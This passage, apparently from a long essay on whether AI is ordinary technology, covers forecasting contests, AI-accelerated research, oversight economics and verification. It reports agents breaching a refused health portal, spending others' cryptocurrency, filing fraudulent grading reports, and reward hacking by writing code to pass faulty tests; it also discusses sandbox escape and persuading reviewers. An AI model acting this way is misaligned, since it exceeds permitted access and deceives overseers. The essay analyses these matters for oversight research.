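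Computers have judged better than people for decades in at least one game, chess. *AI is Not Normal Technology* uses the history of chess as a warning. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov argued for years that a person and a computer together would beat the strongest computer alone. According to the post, by about 2013 the person could no longer improve the computer's play.

The post accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of repeating Kasparov's mistake. In their view, a person with AI help is always at least as intelligent, in any useful sense, as the AI alone. The post replies that this is true by construction, because any improvement in the AI also counts as an improvement in the person who has it. That objection seems right. A chess player who copies every move from a computer will match it, but nobody would say her judgement was essential.

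Narayanan and Kapoor have a better argument about limits. They accept that computers dominate chess, where speed matters, but think that in many other fields people are already close to the best possible performance because the events themselves are partly random. The post's counterexample is protein structure prediction, where people had stalled at about 40% accuracy, a human limit that the AI system AlphaFold passed by reaching about 90%. Political forecasting is a good place to look for another human limit, since Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at it.

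In six seasons, the forecasting platform Metaculus has pitted a team of its professional forecasters against a team of the best AI bots. Wilson (2026) gives the scores in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, where zero is a tie and a negative number means the professionals won.

| Season | Bot team's score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
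| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer gap was 0.26 points (p = 0.935), which means that if the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. That does not prove they are equally good. Some people are still ahead, with professionals taking the top four places in the individual ranking and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring. Most bots are much weaker than the best ones, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

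Other claims that AI has caught up are less convincing. In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a tie on a different test. Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters (people with an exceptional forecasting record), objected in *Not So Fast*. It pointed out that the human scores dated from July 2024 and came from people who worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Some of the questions could also be answered easily from a database, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. The Metaculus contest avoids the problem of outdated human scores, because the professionals competed in the same season as the bots. Good Judgment praised Metaculus for this and added that Metaculus's professionals had won every contest by a large margin, which was true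 until 2026.

Good Judgment's complaint that AI forecasters copy prediction markets is harder to dismiss. An earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown, so it was more or less copying them. When the *Financial Times* tested an AI system on American interest-rate decisions, the system matched the market but relied heavily on market prices, and the superforecasters beat both. A bot that mostly repeats a crowd's opinion could forecast almost as well as the best people in it and still be unable to replace them.

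*AI is Not Normal Technology* says that events are already falsifying Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting. That claim is premature. If people are near the limit of forecasting accuracy, Narayanan and Kapoor should expect the current tie between bots and professionals, and the bots will now level off. If the bots clearly outperform the professionals over the next few seasons, the prediction will have failed.

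Even a clear win would not show that AI can do everything people mean by judgement. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) considers AI's judgement generally worse than people's, but he now thinks forecasting needs less judgement than he once believed. He says that forecasters often rely on judgement because a full analysis would take too long. An AI system can do research in half an hour that would take him a week, and one such system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single question. De Neufville works with the company that built that system, so he has an interest in the matter, but his explanation fits the forecasting results well.

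Some of what people call judgement is therefore a shortcut for prediction, and AI increasingly doesn't need the shortcut. Deciding what an outcome is worth is a different task, which the Metaculus contests do not test. A chess program never has to do it, because the rules of chess define winning. A language model asked whether to pay a small supplier early will give an opinion on what the company owes its suppliers as well as on the odds of a bankruptcy. Even where its opinions are poor, a single model can offer them across thousands of subjects, which no earlier machine could do.

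### Agents that depart from their instructions

When an ordinary program does the wrong thing, it is following its code, and a programmer can correct the code. AI models sometimes go wrong in another way, by passing the check on a task without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) found that the models' output showed awareness that the user did not want this behaviour, and that the models disavowed it when asked, so they were not simply misunderstanding the task.

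OpenAI began to publish such cases after its agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026. By mid-October it had described 19 incidents, most from May or June, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. In one, an unreleased model downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that had refused its request. In another, a model paid for something it needed with someone else's cryptocurrency. Its written reasoning raised the question of permission and then described the funds as "effectively abandoned". In October, a model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports of its own findings.

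The best-known case concerns Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine requested information that a Medicare statistics portal would not release. The agent got past the block and reached non-public files. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, it obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records. The deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, was angrier about the delay, because OpenAI did not tell his government about the incident until 10 September, twelve weeks later. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) suggests this may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

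The nineteen incidents weaken one of Narayanan and Kapoor's premises, that AI does harm when someone deploys it. The model that took the hospital data was an internal one that no customer had ever used. OpenAI has since cut off its models' access to the live internet during training and evaluation. As Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* notes, OpenAI itself warned that its reports were not evidence of how often such incidents happen, and nobody outside the company knows how many tasks its agents completed without trouble.

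To measure how often models cheat, researchers have to give many models the same chances to do so. The security startup Gray Swan did this in 25 scenarios and published the results in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports rates ranging from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 at 4.1% and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 at 50.9%. The rates depend heavily on the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* describes a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety on which Opus 5.5 was again among the most honest models, but had a cheating rate of 11%. A plain instruction such as "do your own work" sometimes reduced cheating.

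Even a cheating rate of 0.8% may be too high. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's argument that agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day, so the target rate should be very close to zero. An agent that cheats at 0.8% of its opportunities is more likely than not to cheat at least once in 100 of them. At a rate of 4.1%, the probability is over 98%. These calculations assume that agents face temptations in ordinary work similar to those in the tests, which may not be true of much of that work.

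An older precedent is Clever Hans, a Berlin horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s, tapping out the answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst worked out that the horse was watching the questioner, whose posture changed slightly when the taps reached the right number. The horse had learned to earn its reward without doing the sum, and nobody had meant to teach it that. Training has probably always produced such shortcuts, in animals and in pupils who cram for exams.

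Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading his questioners' cues, could only mislead people about what horses can do. An AI agent's shortcuts draw on the same skills that make it useful, so an agent that is better at programming is also better at getting past a block. The worst cases of cheating could therefore become more serious even as cheating becomes rarer.

Narayanan and Kapoor call deception an engineering problem, and the wide spread between companies partly supports them. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models took the first seven places, which would be hard to explain if nothing developers did made a difference. But in September OpenAI said that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency* (2026). People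 also have to spot deception in time, which is harder when it is rare because they are less likely to look closely at a system that is nearly always honest.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The strongest evidence that AI is accelerating its own development comes from METR, whose researchers examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed its staff from mid-August to late October 2026. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the pace on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores had risen 1.9-fold, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

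METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI, though it regards that share as very uncertain. If the share is right, a pace that doubled with AI would have risen to about 1.2 times the old pace without it. Staff gave far higher figures in informal polls, saying the latest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), partly because a faster researcher does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. Developers in METR's 2025 trial had also overestimated their speed.

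There are reasons to be careful with the headline figure. METR says that its index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. Outsiders cannot check the work, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged this drawback but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to achieve it. The models that show the acceleration most clearly are also unreleased. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post that takes the new-kind view, concedes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once and otherwise continued at the same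 pace.

A change of method could also explain some of the faster progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and linked it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But OpenAI released the first of these in 2024, within METR's baseline period, so they are unlikely to account for all of a speed-up that began in late 2025.

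Technology has helped to improve itself before. For two centuries, machinists have used lathes to make more accurate lathes, and engineers design each generation of computer chips on computers that run on the last one. If each generation makes research r times as fast, and the next generation needs q times as much research, the time between generations changes by a factor of q/r. When r is 1.5, each generation takes 20% longer than the one before if q is 1.8, and 20% less time if q is 1.2. In theory, the second case would fit an endless series of generations into five times the first interval, but in practice another limit, such as the electricity supply or the time experiments take, would prevent this.

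Clark's own observation that discoveries have become harder to make implies that q is usually above 1. METR's figure suggests that r is now above 1 as well, but one doubling of the pace cannot show which is larger. Researchers would need to see several generations arrive at shrinking intervals to tell. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck over the next 12 months but has little confidence in that conclusion. A naive extrapolation in the post on self-improvement puts full automation of the research less than a year away.

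People are still part of the loop at Anthropic, as they always have been with lathes and chips. Researchers use AI mainly as an assistant, and METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. A loop without people would have no precedent, and Narayanan accepts that it would break his framework. METR reports some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role.

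### Whether dramatic language misleads regulators

Critics of the new-kind view say that it owes much of its persuasiveness to its vocabulary. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, argues that words borrowed from minds and myths distort people's understanding of AI and derail the laws they write about it. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky called "intelligence" a suitcase word because people pack many unrelated abilities into it. Sinha wrote a few days after President Trump told the United Nations that artificial intelligence should be renamed "super intelligence".

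Sinha's best example is "hallucination", the usual word for a language model's false statements. The word suggests a temporary lapse in a system that normally perceives the truth, but the model predicts plausible text in the same way whether the result is true or false. Describing the process plainly leads to better policy, because a regulator who understands it would ask who checks the output, while one who believes in lapses might ask the developer to repair the fault.

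Plain language may not make OpenAI's incidents less worrying. Sinha objects to reports of "rogue agency" and "sandbox breakouts". Without those terms, the Medicare case still involves software that requested data, was refused and obtained non-public files anyway, while the company responsible said nothing for twelve weeks. A regulator could act on those facts without a theory of machine minds.

Comforting metaphors can mislead too. A minister who thinks of AI as a bicycle for the mind will assume that a person is in control. People may also choose dramatic words out of self-interest. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Clark in 2025 of spreading fear to win favourable regulation. Albergotti, who reported the quarrel, judged that Clark was sincere. Either way, Clark's "singularity" is hard to test, but people can measure whether science speeds up, as he forecasts.

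### When differences of degree add up

The table shows that each of the five features has some precedent. Its last row describes AI agents as of December 2026.

| | Behaviour nobody fully specified | Own choice of means | Supplies judgement | Departs from instructions | Speeds up its own development |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Working animals | Yes | Some | Some | Yes | No |
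| Autopilots and trading programs | No | Very little | By fixed rules | No | No |
| Chess programs | Partly | No | In one game | No | No |
| Machine tools and chips | No | No | No | No | Yes, with people designing |
| AI agents | Yes | Yes | In many fields, unevenly | Sometimes | Yes, with people directing |

Working animals are the closest precedent for AI because they act on their own judgment. A sheepdog chooses how to gather the flock, judges when a ewe is about to bolt, and sometimes bites a sheep. People have managed dogs for thousands of years with training, fences and laws that make owners pay for damage. But a good sheepdog takes a year or more to train and can work in only one field at a time. If a farmer could copy a sheepdog that bites 10,000 times overnight, every copy would have the same habit, and people's long experience with dogs would not reassure the neighbours.

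AI has the digital leverage of software, which is easy to copy, but it can also behave unpredictably, as animals do. People were familiar with each of these traits, but until recently they did not have to manage both in the same thing. The choice between "more leverage" and "new in kind" therefore looks partly false, since AI's differences from earlier software matter so much because AI is also easy to copy.

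Differences of degree can also multiply one another. Suppose an agent gets N chances a day to do something harmful, takes a share r of them, isn't stopped in a share u of those cases, and causes damage D each time. The expected daily damage is NruD. Longer tasks raise N, a wider choice of means raises D, and faster development leaves people less time to learn how to lower u. If all four numbers double, the damage rises sixteenfold, although nothing has changed in kind. Narayanan and Kapoor could point out that ordinary precautions benefit from the same arithmetic, since halving all four numbers cuts the damage to a sixteenth.

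For oversight, a difference of degree becomes a difference in kind when a method of control stops working. People can no longer check every invoice when the volume grows from 40 a day to 40,000. They can't check a trained model by reading its rules, as they can with any script, or list every possible action for an agent with a browser, as they can for an autopilot. This test does not neatly separate AI systems from other machines. The same model may be easy to control where it can only approve or hold invoices, but need quite different controls where it can also write emails, open accounts and move money.

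## Whether competition will push people out of decisions

An AI system that can only recommend payments is easier to control than one that makes them. A company, or a whole society, could therefore try to keep people in charge by letting AI advise and leaving every action to a person. The main objection is economic. AI that acts is more useful than AI that advises, people are slow to check what it does, and organisations that stop checking may outcompete those that keep checking. People would then lose control of decisions even if hardly anyone wanted that.

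### Why tools tend to become agents

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and shows the best one, then leaves the driver to decide whether to take it. Karnofsky called this kind of program a tool, as distinct from an agent, which does the same calculation and then acts on the result. In most software, acting on the result is a separate instruction, so programmers can leave it out.

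In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argued that developers would not leave agency out of AI systems for long. One reason is that the steps AI does not speed up limit the speed of the whole process. In Gwern's example, if a person takes up half the time in a high-frequency trading system, better software can at most double the system's speed. No profitable firm in that business can keep many people in that role, which is why Gwern finds Knight Capital's losses unsurprising.

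Requiring human approval also becomes a greater handicap as AI improves. An approval that takes one minute is less than 2% of the total time when the work takes an hour, but half of it when AI does the work in a minute. At some point, an organization may gain by replacing the person with an AI system that is worse in several ways but much faster.

The other reason is that a system that can act learns more efficiently. Suppose it has to learn the largest price discrepancy a company will accept, somewhere between 0% and 10%. If it only sees random past decisions, it needs roughly 1,000 of them to place the limit within a thousandth of that range. If it can choose which cases to ask about, it needs about ten, because each answer can halve the remaining range. Similarly, the Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, but became superhuman by playing against itself.

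Gwern adds a short proof that an agent is never worse than a tool. An agent can always choose to only give advice, so it can match the tool when acting doesn't help and beat it otherwise. The proof assumes that the agent has learned when to hold back, which is a large assumption for oversight, since the OpenAI agent that got into the Medicare portal evidently had not.

Since 2016, the essay's economic argument has held up better than its argument about learning. Language models gained many of their abilities by predicting fixed collections of text, much as a tool would. But developers then gave them tools and trained them to act, and customers wanted the agents. Gwern had conceded that regulation, fear of rare disasters and the danger of many copies failing together could slow or stop the shift to agents, though the pressure towards it would always remain.

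A rule that AI may only advise does not guarantee that people make the decisions, because people check a tool less as they come to trust it. Drivers follow Google Maps without much thought, so a bad route can jam a neighbourhood even though the program only gives directions.

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, by Bengio, Hinton and 23 colleagues (2023; published in *Science* in 2024), extends the worry from firms to whole societies. It warns that companies, governments and militaries might have to cut back on expensive human verification or lose to rivals that did. People would then hand influence to AI systems without the systems having to plot for it. The paper does not estimate how likely this is or how much verification costs in practice, so its warning depends on how strong the competitive pressure turns out to be.

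### Lee's reply: limit access and review the result

The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks this warning shows a failure of imagination. His response in Understanding AI, *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, starts from his own use of Claude Code, a coding agent that runs commands on the user's computer. The agent asked for permission before doing anything risky, but he often did not understand what it wanted to do or why. The requests became annoying, so he gave it blanket permission for many common commands. Lee accepts that this is exactly the dilemma Bengio and Hinton described.

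He thinks the solution is to limit what an agent can reach. Claude Code could only access files in the folder where it was working, so letting it edit them freely was fairly safe. Other coding agents work in a sandbox, a separate virtual computer meant to keep them from affecting anything else. Security engineers call the general rule least privilege. For example, a new employee gets a key to her own office but not to her colleagues' offices.

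Lee points out that companies can apply this rule more strictly to AI than to people. An employee does many different things in a week, and nobody can predict everything she will need. But a company can start a new copy of an agent for each task and give it only what that task requires. If the result is bad, the company can delete the copy and try again.

Work has to leave the sandbox eventually, and Lee then relies on review. Software companies already record every change so that they can undo it. They run automated tests, ask an experienced developer to read the change, and often release it to 1% of users first. They developed these practices to catch human programmers' mistakes. A video game startup might skip some of them, while a hospital might test for months. Lee expects coding agents to make review more thorough, because they can write tests and leave programmers more time to read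 code. One of his readers said that, in his experience, tests written by AI were often elaborate but tested very little.

Outside software, organisations also tend to handle big decisions by writing a proposal, reviewing it and then carrying it out. Engineers produce blueprints before a company builds a factory, and an ethics board reads the plan before a clinical trial begins. The pace of physical work usually limits the last step, which is Lee's main reason for doubting that competition will eliminate review. Suppose AI draws a perfect blueprint in five minutes and the factory takes 18 months to build. A rival that skipped a month of review would finish only about 5% sooner.

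The people who approve such plans are rarely in a hurry. Banks and hospitals could already work much faster with less bureaucracy, but a serious mistake would hurt them more than the extra speed would help. Review can also improve a plan, no matter how intelligent the system that wrote it is. A chief executive who reads the plan may realise that she forgot to mention an important goal, or may know something from a private conversation that nobody told the AI.

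Lee takes a similar view of AI systems that deceive people. Employees sometimes lie for their own benefit too, and companies have long used audits and divided authority to limit the damage. He does not apply this argument to engineered viruses, which he considers a serious danger, or to a single AI system that rapidly becomes more powerful than all of humanity, which he does not expect.

### Where the reply is weaker

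Lee's argument works best for a few large decisions, because slow execution leaves time for review but doesn't reduce the labour it takes. A company may have 30 days to pay an invoice, so a day's delay for review does little harm. But checking 40,000 invoices a day still takes 83 people. A rival that dismisses its reviewers saves their wages even if it pays suppliers no sooner.

Some decisions are also urgent. One reader of Understanding AI asked whether anyone would want a bodyguard to wait for approval. Lee replied that combat is one of the harder cases, and that he expects armies to give machines some authority and this to have bad consequences. He thinks a drone may decide when to fire at its assigned target, while generals will still decide where to send it.

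Readers also objected, more generally, that Lee's methods fail against very capable systems. Such a system might break out of its sandbox or persuade the person approving its plans. Even without any deception, people might stop reading the plans if they were excellent for long enough.

Lee answered that he does not share the intuition that enough intelligence overcomes every obstacle, because knowledge, relationships and physical resources matter too. Neither side gave much evidence for its intuition. The 2026 incidents at OpenAI have since shown that agents well short of superintelligence can sometimes get past technical barriers. Least privilege still reduces the damage an agent can do, but companies should not treat it as a guarantee.

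Another reader expected people to defer to AI as they defer to human experts, especially if their managers call it superhuman. Lee pointed to lawyers who filed AI's work without checking it. Some got into serious trouble, and he thinks the profession learned from this. That is a reasonable account of mistakes that people notice quickly, such as a citation to a nonexistent case, but it is less reassuring about mistakes that stay hidden for years or a first mistake so large that nobody can learn from it.

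### Work that is cheap to do and expensive to check

How long a mistake stays hidden is central to the model in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, by the economists Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu. They expect AI to acquire much of the human judgement that Agrawal and colleagues treat as the scarce ingredient that makes AI valuable, and think that verification of its work will be scarce instead. A manager who can recognise good work from one AI agent may not have time to check the work of a hundred.

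The model ranks tasks from i = 0, the easiest to automate, to i = 1, the hardest. Each task has a cost to automate and a cost to verify:

c_A(i) = i/K

c_H(i) = w·t(i)/S

Here K is computing power combined with stored knowledge, w is the wage, t(i) is the time before a mistake is discovered, and S is people's stock of experience. A faulty line of code may fail within milliseconds, while a bad investment can take years to fail. Whoever approves the investment is responsible for it throughout, so the model counts the wait as a cost even if reading the proposal takes an hour. Experience lowers this cost because an expert can often foresee the problem.

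Companies automate a task if c_A is below the wage. They can afford to check it if c_H is below B, the most they will pay for a check. The share of tasks that pass the first test is m_A, and the share that pass the second is m_H. The measurability gap is Δm = m_A − m_H. The verifiable share, s, is the share of tasks that pass both tests.

Suppose there are 100 tasks. AI can do 60 of them more cheaply than people, people can afford to check 50, and 40 are in both groups. The two tests divide the tasks into four zones:

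| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone: 40 | Runaway risk zone: 20 |
| Expensive to automate | Human artisan zone: 10 | Pure tacit zone: 30 |

The danger is in the runaway risk zone, where a company saves money by using AI but cannot afford to check the work. If computing power grows until AI can do all 100 tasks cheaply and nothing else changes, the safe zone grows from 40 tasks to 50 and the risk zone from 20 to 50.

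In the original example, 20 tasks are in the risk zone, but the measurability gap is only 10 because it subtracts the 10 artisan tasks, which people can check but AI cannot yet do cheaply. Catalini, Hui and Wu acknowledge that the gap is a net figure, but they still use it to predict how far AI will drift from what people want. If there were 20 artisan tasks instead of 10, the gap would be zero and their equation would predict no drift, even though nobody could afford to check the 20 tasks in the risk zone.

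They measure the resulting harm as

X = (1 − τ)(1 − s)L.

In this formula, L is the amount of work AI does, τ is its alignment, from 0 to 1, and s is the checkable share of the work AI actually does, which is 40 out of 60 in the example, or two thirds. If AI does 900 hours of work a day and τ is 0.9, then 30 of those hours are both unchecked and misaligned. Catalini, Hui and Wu call such work a "Trojan Horse" because it looks useful at first. Their examples include code that passes every test but contains a serious security flaw, and a hedge fund that earns steady returns by taking risks nobody can see until the fund collapses.

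### Two ways to lose expertise

Catalini, Hui and Wu give a formal version of the worry that AI will take over the work in which juniors learn their trade. In their model the stock of experience changes according to

dS/dt = T + P − δS,

where T is the time people spend on work that AI could also learn to do, P is the time they spend on deliberate practice, and δ is the rate at which experience fades. If these stay constant, S settles at (T + P)/δ.

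For example, if T is 0.4, P is 0.1 and δ is 0.1 a year, experience settles at 5. If AI takes over most of the routine work and T falls to 0.1, experience eventually falls to 2, and each check then costs two and a half times as much. Half of that fall takes about seven years, so a company might save on junior staff for a long time before it noticed the loss of experience. To keep experience at 5, its staff would have to raise practice from 0.1 to 0.4, spending as much time on it as they once spent on routine work.

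The paper calls this the Missing Junior Loop. As evidence, it cites a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. This fits the first half of the mechanism, but employment figures don't measure whether people have become worse at checking. Simulated practice could help, as it does for pilots. But by the paper's reasoning, AI could also learn any task that a simulator reproduces perfectly.

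Existing experts face what the paper calls the Codifier's Curse. When a clerk corrects an invoice agent, her corrections become training data, which adds to K and makes her work cheaper to automate. If she refused to help, somebody with similar experience would probably accept the pay. Her corrections should also help the agent avoid the mistakes she found, so the harm to her is clearer than any harm to the company's oversight. The paper mentions the curse in its core model but leaves it out of the equations.

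A similar equation describes alignment. People improve it by steering and checking, and it decays when AI does more than people can check. It settles at

τ* = V/(V + ηΔm),

where V is the time people spend on steering and checking and η is how quickly unchecked AI drifts. If V and ηΔm are both 0.1, alignment settles at a half. Raising V to 0.4 brings it to 0.8. If people stop checking altogether while a gap remains, it decays towards zero.

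### What the model proves and what it assumes

Catalini, Hui and Wu prove that, in their model, enough computing power eventually makes AI cheaper than people at every task. They also prove that the verifiable share can never exceed the share people can afford to check, and that a bigger checking budget, more practice or faster feedback never reduces the verifiable share. They also derive the levels at which experience and alignment settle.

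But they take the wage, the checking budget and the growth of computing power as given. They also assume that AI pushes people out of the work that trains them, and that unchecked AI drifts. In their model, computing power (K) lowers the cost of doing a task but not the cost of human checking, so the widening gap follows almost directly.

The model's results depend on its wage assumption. The core model holds the wage fixed, but in an extension, experts' pay rises faster than their experience. If pay rises with experience to the power 1.5, someone with four times the experience earns eight times as much, and each of her checks costs twice as much. This could explain why many companies will not hire the best people to check AI. But the same assumption reverses the Missing Junior Loop, because a less experienced workforce would check more cheaply.

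*Some Simple Economics of AGI* also has a problem with how it defines verification. When a machine takes over a check, as an automated test does, the paper reclassifies that check as execution. The verification left to people is then whatever checking machines cannot yet do, so it is bound to look like a bottleneck. The model cannot determine how much will be left. That is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs a lot between, say, programming and investment.

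### A $30 check on a $1 report

A much simpler model is enough for the argument about competition. Suppose an AI system writes reports for $1 each. A report is worth $50 if it is right and nothing if it is wrong, and 4% of reports are wrong. An expert can catch every wrong report, but checking costs $30 per report. A wrong report that nobody catches does $1,000 of harm, but the firm that sold it has to pay only $300 of that.

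A report brings in $48 on average. If it is checked, that leaves $48 − $1 − $30 = $17. Without a check, society subtracts $40 of expected harm instead of the $30 fee, but the firm subtracts only $12.

| Gain per report | Society | Firm that bears $300 of the harm | Firm that bears all $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a check | $17 | $17 | $17 |
| Without a check | $7 | $35 | $7 |

The check leaves society $10 better off but the firm $18 worse off. Without it, the firm's costs are $13 a report, including the damages it expects to pay. A rival that keeps checking has costs of $31 a report and will struggle to match the firm's price. Bengio and colleagues fear this situation, which can arise even when nobody is reckless or mistaken about the risks.

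If the firm is liable for the full $1,000, its expected cost without a check rises to $41, which is $10 more than the cost with one, so competition now keeps people in the decision instead of pushing them out. Checking becomes cheaper once the firm has to pay more than $750 per error, because 4% of $750 is $30, the added cost of checking. If victims can prove only 60% of errors, damages have to exceed $1,250 per proven error.

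Catalini, Hui and Wu reach the same conclusion for firms that choose how much effort to put into checking. A firm checks too little whenever it bears less than the full harm. They expect strict liability to lead AI companies to sell an insured result instead of the agent's work. Bengio and colleagues also want developers and owners of the most advanced systems to be liable for harm they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented.

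Liability has limits, however. A firm with $1 million cannot pay for $1 billion of harm, so making it liable for the full amount adds little deterrence. Compulsory insurance would help if an insurer could estimate the risk, which is difficult when the models change every few months. Liability is also weaker when a mistake takes a long time to come to light, since the firm may no longer exist by then.

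Making checks cheaper can work as well as raising damages. If a check cost $10, even the firm that bears only $300 of the harm would check, because it would otherwise expect to pay $12. Better AI can make checks less worthwhile. If only 1% of reports were wrong, the expected harm would fall to $10, and society would gain more without the $30 check ($38.50) than with it ($18.50). So it is sometimes right for people to drop out of a decision.

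The example also assumes that the expert catches every wrong report. If she caught only half of them, her work would prevent $20 of expected harm at a cost of $30, and a law requiring the check would keep a person in the process at a net loss to society. Before requiring a check, legislators would need to know what share of mistakes people catch.

### A proof nobody could read

In November 2026 mathematicians received an AI-generated proof far too long for anyone to check by reading. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the proof was about 17 million lines of code. Reading it at one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would take about 24 working years.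 But the day after the announcement, the nonprofit that develops the proof's programming language said it had "full confidence" that the proof was correct.

Microsoft developed the language, Lean, in the early 2010s to verify software. Mathematicians adopted it because, as Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains, it reduces the need to check the same work repeatedly by hand. Each step of a Lean proof must follow from the axioms or earlier steps by fixed rules. A small program called the kernel checks every step the same way, regardless of whether a person or an AI wrote it or how they thought of it.

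Lean can check Claude's work even though both are computer programs. Claude produces text statistically, while Lean's kernel applies its rules literally, so the two are unlikely to make the same mistake. Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others.

People still had to check that the code proved the right statement, since a flawless proof of a slightly different one would also pass. TecnoAndroid's *Ipotesi di Riemann, la dimostrazione con Claude passa i test Lean* reports that experts compared the formal statement with the accepted one. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo separately compiled 175,187 modules of the code and checked which axioms the theorems relied on. A statement is far shorter than its proof, so people can read it carefully and be more confident in millions of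 lines that nobody reads.

This is a serious counterexample to the cost curve in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, because computing power made both the work and the check cheaper. The paper itself lists mathematical proofs among the cases of "easy verification", so the example does not contradict all of it. But it shows that AI's work can become much longer and harder without becoming harder to check. That was possible here because people could specify in advance exactly what would count as correct.

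Few jobs allow that. In the invoice office, a program can confirm that the amount paid matches the order and that the supplier's account is on the approved list. It cannot prove that the company needed 200 crates, or that a supplier's explanation for a late delivery is honest. Similarly, a programmer can sometimes prove that code meets its specification, but the customer may have wanted something else.

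People may also not understand a correct result. The mathematician James Maynard said that establishing a theorem is different from explaining why it is true, and that someone still has to find the essential ideas in the code. The explanation of a theorem can wait, but a hospital that received a proven-optimal treatment plan might reasonably want an explanation before using it, because its doctors would have to recognise when a patient did not fit the plan's assumptions.

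### When AI checks AI

When nobody can write a complete rule for what is correct, a company may ask one AI system to check another. Catalini, Hui and Wu model this by letting the company use the cheaper checker, either a person at a cost of w·t/S or an AI at ξ/K, where ξ is the computing work a check requires. As K grows, the AI checker becomes almost free, and nearly every task seems affordable to check.

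They think much of this confidence is false because the two systems may share blind spots. If the worker's checks miss 10% of mistakes and an independent reviewer also misses 10%, only 1% get past both. If both miss the same mistakes, 10% still get through, though people feel safer. The model represents this with a "correlation penalty" that makes alignment decay much faster when AI does the checking. The size of the penalty is an assumption that no data in the model support.

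*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides some relevant evidence from 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code would fail it. Agents could accept the failure, report the test, or cheat by writing code to pass it, which their instructions forbade. In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing that a teammate's cheat had passed, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

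In one experiment, Vaid added an AI reviewer that read the code. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats, so shared blind spots were hardly a problem. But cheating still spread, and 59 of 172 workers cheated after seeing the cheat in the record, nearly always labeled as rejected.

Vaid offers two explanations. The first is that agents may treat an accepted cheat as permission, and they often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning. Even with no cheat in view, adding a single sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted raised cheating from 4 of 68 agents to 30 of 68. The second is that any cheat in the record, accepted or not, shows other agents how to get past the test. That would explain why rejection did not help more. When agents were told in a note that an audit had reversed an earlier acceptance, copying fell only from 96% to 68%.

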